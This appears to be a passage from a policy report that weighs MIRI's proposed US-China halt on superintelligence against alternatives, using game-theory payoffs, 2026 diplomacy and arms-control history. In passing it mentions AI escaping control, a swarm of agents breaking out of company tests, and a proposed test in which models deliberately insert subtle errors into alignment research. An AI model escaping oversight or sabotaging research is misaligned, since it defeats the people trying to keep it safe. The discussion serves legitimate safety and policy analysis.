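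How convincing MIRI's reply is depends on how much a slowdown would improve the chance of keeping control. Suppose racing guarantees that the United States builds superintelligence first but gives only a 50% chance of controlling it, while a joint slowdown makes the United States and China equally likely to build it first. Someone who values a controllable Chinese superintelligence half as much as an American one should prefer the slowdown if it raises the chance of control above 67%. Someone who sees no value in the Chinese one has no reason to prefer the slowdown, because even certain control would only make the two options equal. But if racing gave just a 5% chance of control, as people close to MIRI's view might estimate, the first person should prefer a slowdown that raised the chance above about 7%, and the second should prefer one that raised it above 10%.

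### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks and co-authors published in 2025, describes what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which is similar to MIRI's threat of sabotage. If one country came close to building an AI that could give it a decisive advantage, its rivals would disable the project, so nobody would risk getting that close. Rivals could hack the project, corrupt its models or, in an extreme case, destroy its data centres. The attraction is that this requires very little trust. Governments that would never sign a treaty might still fear each other enough to hold back, and training a frontier model takes so many chips that rivals have a good chance of noticing.

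But the balance could easily fail. Barnett and Scher explain that AI projects would need enough security to keep terrorists from stealing a model, but not so much that rival governments couldn't watch and sabotage them. A country that feared an attack would have good reason to bury its data centres and hide its progress, which would make its rivals more likely to strike based on bad information. Countries might also tolerate an AI that seemed useful only for business, even though it could still escape control.

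Agreements could make deterrence more stable by letting countries monitor each other's projects and limit the equipment they build. MIRI cites as precedents the START treaties and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships. With enough inspection, deterrence would begin to look like MIRI's draft agreement, in which force is the last resort. Plan A also relies on deterrence, since each side could destroy the other's computing power. Under a treaty, however, countries should have better evidence and other options before they attack. If China or the United States blocked inspections, MIRI's agreement would have much the same dangers as deterrence without a treaty.

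### Building defences and adapting

Some people would rather protect society from AI than restrict it. Vitalik Buterin's 2023 proposal for "defensive acceleration" calls for heavy investment in technologies that favour defenders. AI could help with defence. A model that finds a flaw in a company's software can help fix it before an attacker finds it, and Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best tools against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. Defences have value even if superintelligence never arrives.

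Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about defences against criminals and terrorists because some weapons are much easier to make than to counter. Vaccinating the world against a new disease, for example, would take far longer than sending out a software fix, which a company can do overnight. MIRI's larger objection is that these defences do nothing to align a superintelligence, which could be better at getting round them than any human attacker.

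Adapting as problems appear makes more sense if AI changes the world over decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. One reader of Astral Codex Ten complained that if AI brought only useful inventions, slowing it would make the world worse for no reason. Another wanted both MIRI and the AI Futures Project to say more about what should happen if AI's self-improvement stalls. That would improve either plan, since governments might otherwise keep emergency rules long after the emergency. Meanwhile, governments could build better defences under any of these plans, so the disagreement is over whether defences are enough.

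### How a halt would end

Barnett and Scher would end a halt when the field had "justified confidence" that progress could resume without a risk of catastrophe. Scher and colleagues also cite a public statement from late 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, which calls for a ban on building superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Neither condition comes with a test that an official could apply. In practice the Executive Council would decide, so either the United States or China could keep the halt going on its own.

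Critics of the draft therefore say that it provides no way to end the halt. A defender replied in an online discussion that the agreement creates a body that can change the rules and could approve new development once researchers produced credible safety cases, meaning structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe. The defender added that MIRI does want superintelligence eventually, and that people who know more should settle the details later. It is reasonable to leave the scientific details for later. But governments could decide now who would judge a safety case, how quickly, and whether one country could block it, and a country asked to give up its best AI for decades would probably want to know these rules.

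A supporter of Plan A made the more serious criticism that the research ban would slow work on alignment and so prolong the halt. The same person agreed that the world *might* need to stop for decades but not that it *must*, and thought MIRI's report blurred the two. Scher and colleagues do write "potentially decades", and they want an agreement that could last that long in case researchers need the time. The draft would also allow a shorter halt. Researchers who hit a real obstacle could ask for an exception, though they would depend on the Council to grant it. Alexander suggests also using a long pause to find ways to increase human intelligence, so that the people who eventually tackled alignment would be better at it.

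The agreement may not last, and Astral Codex Ten gives three reasons to finish within a decade or two. First, arms treaties eventually fall apart. The START treaties lasted a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely two years. Second, AI gets cheaper to build, and inspection that doesn't rely on trust becomes impossible once a university-sized computer is enough to build it. Third, a cheating country might hide some chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of the chips, and that a country using the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of about a million missing chips is closer to 5% of the world's total, and a country that controlled most of those might need considerably less time.

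Supporters of Plan A also report that such agreements often break down in their war games. Knowing that a game is about to end may make players reckless, but real leaders would have much longer to change their minds.

A halt could also make later AI progress more abrupt. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that Plan A would hold back AI software while companies kept building hardware, so an AI that escaped the limits could use far more chips to improve itself. The paper compares this to stopping a fire outside a city and then filling the city with wooden structures for studying the fire, which would spread much faster if it got in.

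MIRI's draft has a milder form of the problem. It would keep existing chips running and replace those that wore out. When the limits ended, those chips would be ready for very large training runs, and developers could try any ideas they had not been allowed to test. If the halt ended by agreement, the Council could raise the limits in small steps and study each new generation before allowing the next. But if the halt collapsed, nobody would enforce those steps, so a cap on chip production would matter more than a careful plan for lifting the limits.

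### What a choice between the plans depends on

Whether an alternative to a halt would be enough depends largely on how hard alignment is. Amodei hopes that one or two extra years would make a large difference, in which case pacing might be enough. Lifland thinks many years are necessary, and MIRI thinks it could take decades. If it does take decades, a 90-day waiting period would hardly help.

Someone who agrees with MIRI that alignment would take people decades might still choose Plan A if AI near human level could do most of the alignment work while safeguards contained it. If AI couldn't provide that help, Plan A would mainly bring the world closer to the danger.

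Whether a halt is better than the alternatives also depends on how long it could last. If people working without AI would need 25 years to solve alignment, a 30-year halt would be long enough, but one that collapsed after 10 years would leave the problem unsolved and the chips ready for use. Someone who expects an early collapse therefore has a reason to accept the risks of using near-human AI for alignment research, even if they doubt that it can be trusted.

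Whether AI can help with alignment research is the question researchers can investigate soonest. They could give today's models alignment problems that people have solved but not published, tell some of the models to slip in subtle mistakes, and see how many the reviewers catch. If the reviewers missed most of them, that would be a strong reason to halt AI development before models got any better at the work.

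## Whether the United States and China would agree

MIRI's draft agreement needs both the United States and China from the start, because MIRI doubts that a halt in one country would achieve much. Amodei would instead begin with the democracies and bring in authoritarian states later.

### Why one country cannot stop alone

If the United States paused alone, Scher and colleagues expect China would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but let everyone else continue, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Scher and colleagues call this a collective action problem. Several people who run AI companies say they fear superintelligence, but each expects the others to build it anyway.

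The six-month estimate still looks reasonable, though it may be slightly too long. The Chinese commentator Zhou Li argues in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (2026) that the gap keeps narrowing. Zhou points out that Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, came fourth among 189 models in one independent ranking, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. But such rankings leave out models that American companies have not released. China is further behind in chips. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A Chinese company might therefore match the most advanced American models fairly soon but take much longer to get far beyond them.

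A country could still gain something by holding back alone. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) warns that rivals who saw American AI as a severe enough threat might take extreme action to prevent it. The paper suggests that the United States show it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. That might make a war less likely, but it would not stop anyone from building superintelligence.

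### From hotlines to binding limits

MIRI's route to a treaty has six stages, which Scher and colleagues call a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. In the first stage, the United States and China would make a joint promise about cyberattacks, building on a 2024 understanding that AI would not control nuclear weapons. In the second, they would open secure lines of communication, announce large training runs, and exchange confidential annual reports on their most important AI systems. These reports would include the locations of data centres but not the models' weights.

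The two countries would negotiate binding limits and test inspections in the third stage, then bring the agreement into force in the fourth. The last two stages cover solving alignment and building superintelligence safely. Scher and colleagues also list steps that governments could take immediately, such as opening hotlines, tracking chips and not building secret data centres.

Arms control has usually developed this way, but usually slowly. The United States and the Soviet Union began talks on limiting strategic weapons in 1969 and didn't sign START until 1991. MIRI gives no dates for its stages. If AI keeps improving at its 2026 pace, the limits could be out of date before negotiators reach the third stage.

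### When it pays to stop

Whether either government would want to stop depends on what its leaders think superintelligence would do. Suppose each can race or stop, and scores the outcomes from 0 to 10. In this invented example, building a superintelligence first and controlling it scores 10, a joint halt scores 6, and a race that leaves the two countries roughly level scores 4. Extinction scores 0, and so does stopping while the rival wins. The table shows how the American government's average score changes with the risk that superintelligence kills everyone. China's scores are the same with the countries reversed.

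| Outcome | No risk | 10% risk | 50% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US races and China stops | 10 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Both stop | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Both race | 4 | 3.6 | 2 | 0.4 |
| The US stops and China races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If there is no risk, the United States does better by racing whatever China does. Its payoff is 10 instead of 6 if China stops, and 4 instead of 0 if China races. The same is true for China, so both race and get 4, although each would get 6 if both stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. With a 10% risk, both still race.

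Above 40%, racing against a country that has stopped is worth less than a joint halt. At 50%, racing is worth 5 and a joint halt is worth 6, so neither country wants to break a joint halt. But neither wants to stop alone, so a race can also continue indefinitely. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Fortune (2026) published an argument that competition over AI resembles this game more than a race.

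In a stag hunt, each side's decision depends on how much it trusts the other. At a 50% risk of catastrophe, the American government should stop only if it thinks there is less than a one in three chance that China is secretly racing. At a 90% risk, it should stop even if it thinks China is very probably cheating, because winning the race would be worth so little.

Inspection can make a halt stable when the risk is lower. Suppose that when one country catches the other cheating, it starts racing too, so the cheat gains no lead. At a 10% risk, the figure MIRI's policy case rests on, cheating is then not worthwhile if the chance of getting caught in time is above about 56%. Two governments that believed the risk was 10% would both be better off with a halt, but each would still be tempted to cheat if it thought it could hide a data centre.

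In November 2026 the legal scholars Craig Martin and Michael Kelly argued in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. Their second article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argues that governments can restrict AI development in ways that others can verify and audit. With the scores above, their conclusion about restraint holds only if leaders think the risk is high or expect to catch cheats. Wagman (2026) states the condition more carefully in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, arguing that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is restrained too.

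### Second place and trade leverage

China is behind the United States, though the table treats them as equals. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get China to agree to a mutual slowdown.

If a joint halt were worth only 3 to China, because it would be stuck behind the United States, then at a 10% risk China would prefer to keep racing, which is worth 3.6. Better inspection would not change that preference. The United States could make the halt more attractive, for instance by selling China more chips for permitted uses, or make racing less attractive by cutting off supplies.

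Salib and Goldstein discuss pacing, under which American companies would keep advancing. A halt might suit China somewhat better, since it would at least stop the American lead from growing, but the United States would keep its stronger models and better chips.

American leverage is also limited. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* notes that China controls about 70% of the world's supply of rare earths and has restricted their export, and that Chinese supply chains found ways around American tariffs. Bessent says China has ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it is allowed to buy, because it is trying to build its own. If it succeeds, a threat to withhold chips will be much weaker. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes American policy as divided between making deals over chips and strictly enforcing the controls.

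Others want to keep trade out of AI safety talks. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, says that existential risks must not become bargaining chips. That is good advice for talks about accidents, which both sides want to avoid regardless of tariffs. It is harder to follow in negotiating MIRI's agreement, which is partly a trade treaty because it would require counting every AI chip and controlling its sale.

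A deal may become easier as China catches up. An article in Lawfare argues that the closer two countries are in a race for a powerful military technology, the more sense a truce makes. China Books Review's *Before parity* similarly predicts no credible talks on control until China has comparable capabilities, because that happened with the Soviet Union and nuclear weapons. *IAEA Solution* (2022) is less encouraging. In its formal model, the leading country shares some of its technology in return for restraint, and this works only if the gap between the two countries is neither too small nor too large.

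### What the two leaders agreed in 2026

Official talks on AI stopped after one meeting in Geneva in May 2024. The Carnegie Endowment explains that the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to try again.

During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the two leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", so despite its name, the dialogue is not specifically about AI that surpasses people. The White House did not define what would count as an incident.

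The channel resembles the hotline in MIRI's second stage, and it could be useful if another swarm of agents broke out of a company's tests. But neither government promised to give notice of training runs, disclose its data centres or accept any limits. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control".

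The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be allowed to take major military action by itself. The next day Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". China's published account was vaguer. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi called for coordination on AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, but mentions no military agreement.

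Even if both sides understood it the same way, the Shenzhen promise covers how armies use AI, not how capable AI may become, so a country could keep it and still train a superintelligence. Both sides may also have given up little by making it. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says that in an earlier understanding on AI, each side already thought restraint was in its own interest, and they negotiated only when and how to announce it. MIRI's agreement, by contrast, would require each country to give up something it wants.

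Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

By MIRI's own plan, then, the two countries have done part of the first stage and a little of the second.

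### China's warnings about human survival

In September, after American researchers warned that AI could cause human extinction, Chinese officials dismissed what they saw as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). But Chinese scientists have given similar warnings. In July, Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, told a conference there that the risk of AI causing human extinction had always existed, as Guancha's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026) reports.

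In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an article warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that people did not intend and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) quotes the China specialist Matt Sheehan, who calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese publication. But the article did not call for slowing AI development, and it may not reflect official policy. The same post describes Chinese AI companies as increasingly convinced that human-level AI is coming, but not that superintelligence is. One of them, Zhipu, wants its next model to train itself.

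A second article followed on 27 November. Qiushi's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) says that AI must always remain under human control, but that there is little chance of broad international agreement soon. It proposes starting with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. It also opposes stretching the idea of national security to cover AI, and says each country should be free to choose its own rules.

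Cooperation on flood warnings might build some trust, but it wouldn't test whether either country would let inspectors into a data centre. MIRI's draft would also clash with two of China's stated aims. China wants the United Nations to have a central role, but the draft leaves control with two governments. China also promotes open-source AI, and the draft would ban publishing much of the research behind it. The two-country council might suit Trump better than a UN agency, but his government objects to international control of AI in general.

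### Other governments and the United Nations

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His proposal is closer to MIRI's aim than anything Trump and Xi have announced, but he cannot make any country take part, and a framework for managing risks need not include a halt.

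Two weeks earlier, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. Without those two countries, even a much stricter text would not have covered most frontier development.

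### American politics

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) describes a surge of public attention afterwards. The attention brought MIRI's main claim to a very large audience, but it did not commit anyone to a treaty.

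Later that month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. As Reason explained in November, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill could restrain American companies about as much as MIRI's draft would, but it would not apply in China, so by itself it would do little to delay superintelligence.

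A ban is unlikely to pass soon. The Republicans lost ground in the November midterm elections, but Trump could veto it. Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. This would stop one of the developments MIRI fears most, but companies could still use human researchers to build larger models.

*A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti, who runs the advocacy group ControlAI, and co-authors, proposes that governments prevent the development of superintelligence for 20 years. This is close to MIRI's aim, but the paper would ban training only above a computing limit a thousand times MIRI's.

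Many voters seem sympathetic. In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64% said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever. But that institute campaigns for a ban, and the poll predates the events of 2026. People can also support a ban in a poll without thinking about what they would give up for it, and they might answer very differently if asked about inspectors from China working in American data centres.

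### The case that they will not agree

Many specialists expected little from the September summit, and so far they have been right. Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, predicted "little agreement". Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping deal to slow AI was unlikely but that the two countries could cooperate on AI's worst dangers.

Distrust is one reason the United States and China might not agree. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recalls that earlier talks turned into exchanges of grievances or broke down over unrelated matters. A social media account linked to China's state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could be another attempt to contain China. That suspicion is easy to understand, since the United States restricts chip sales to China in the name of security. American officials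 would be just as suspicious of a Chinese promise to stop, because they could not be sure of finding every hidden data centre.

Both countries also have a lot of money at stake, because a halt would disappoint investors who have paid for AI chips. Bessent said in May that the United States did not want to "stifle innovation" and wanted as much innovation as possible with the highest level of safety, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. A government that believes it can have both innovation and safety has little reason to accept MIRI's agreement.

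AI is valuable to armies too. In the war with Iran that began in February 2026, an American system that uses AI helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). MIRI's draft would let both countries keep such systems, but neither could build a more capable general model to run them. Bessent considers a technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which is an argument for continuing to develop AI even when the danger is clear.

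China has another reason to refuse. Its leaders might wonder why they should stop just as their companies approach the frontier. They also want to lead in AI and not only to contain it, as their new World AI Cooperation Organization shows. Xinhua's *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026) describes the organization as meant to speed up AI development in poorer countries.

Finally, warnings may not lead to action. Company leaders have warned of extinction for years while building the technology. After the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation, the two governments agreed to talk, and one of them then tightened its chip controls. Neither has acted as though it thinks the risk of extinction is 50%. Whatever their leaders say, both governments seem to be acting on the first or second column of the table.

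This last objection is probably the most important, because the others depend partly on it. A government that really believed a superintelligence would kill its own people would see little commercial or military value in building one, and would not want to catch up. It would still distrust its rival but would tolerate much more uncertainty about cheating.

### Whether arms control offers hope

MIRI replies that a policy can look impossible until it passes, and arms control offers good examples. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and ten months later they signed a treaty banning all but underground nuclear tests. In November 1983 the Soviet Union walked out of talks on medium-range missiles, but four years later it agreed to destroy all of them.

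But arms control has also failed. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union, which was behind in developing the bomb and did not want to stay behind, rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949. A treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996 but has still not come into force.

The successful treaties also required less than MIRI's proposal does. After the 1963 test ban, the United States and the Soviet Union kept testing weapons underground and building better ones. The missile treaty removed one class of weapon and left each side with thousands of others. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is closer to MIRI's proposal, because its members gave up a whole field of weapons. But it had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme after signing it.

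These cases show that hostile governments can change their minds within a year or so, especially after a fright. But they don't make a halt likely, and the failure of 1946 is uncomfortably similar to the present situation. AI also hasn't yet frightened the American and Chinese governments as the Cuban crisis frightened the American and Soviet ones. The attack on Hugging Face harmed a company, but it didn't make any leader fear for the country's survival.

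The test ban also took a long time to prepare. Diplomats had been negotiating since 1958, and scientists from both sides had spent years arguing over how to detect a secret explosion. When their leaders wanted a treaty, much of the work was already done. This is a good reason to write drafts like MIRI's before anyone is ready to sign them, and to start joint tests of chip inspection now. American and Chinese officials have barely begun to discuss how they would detect a secret training run.
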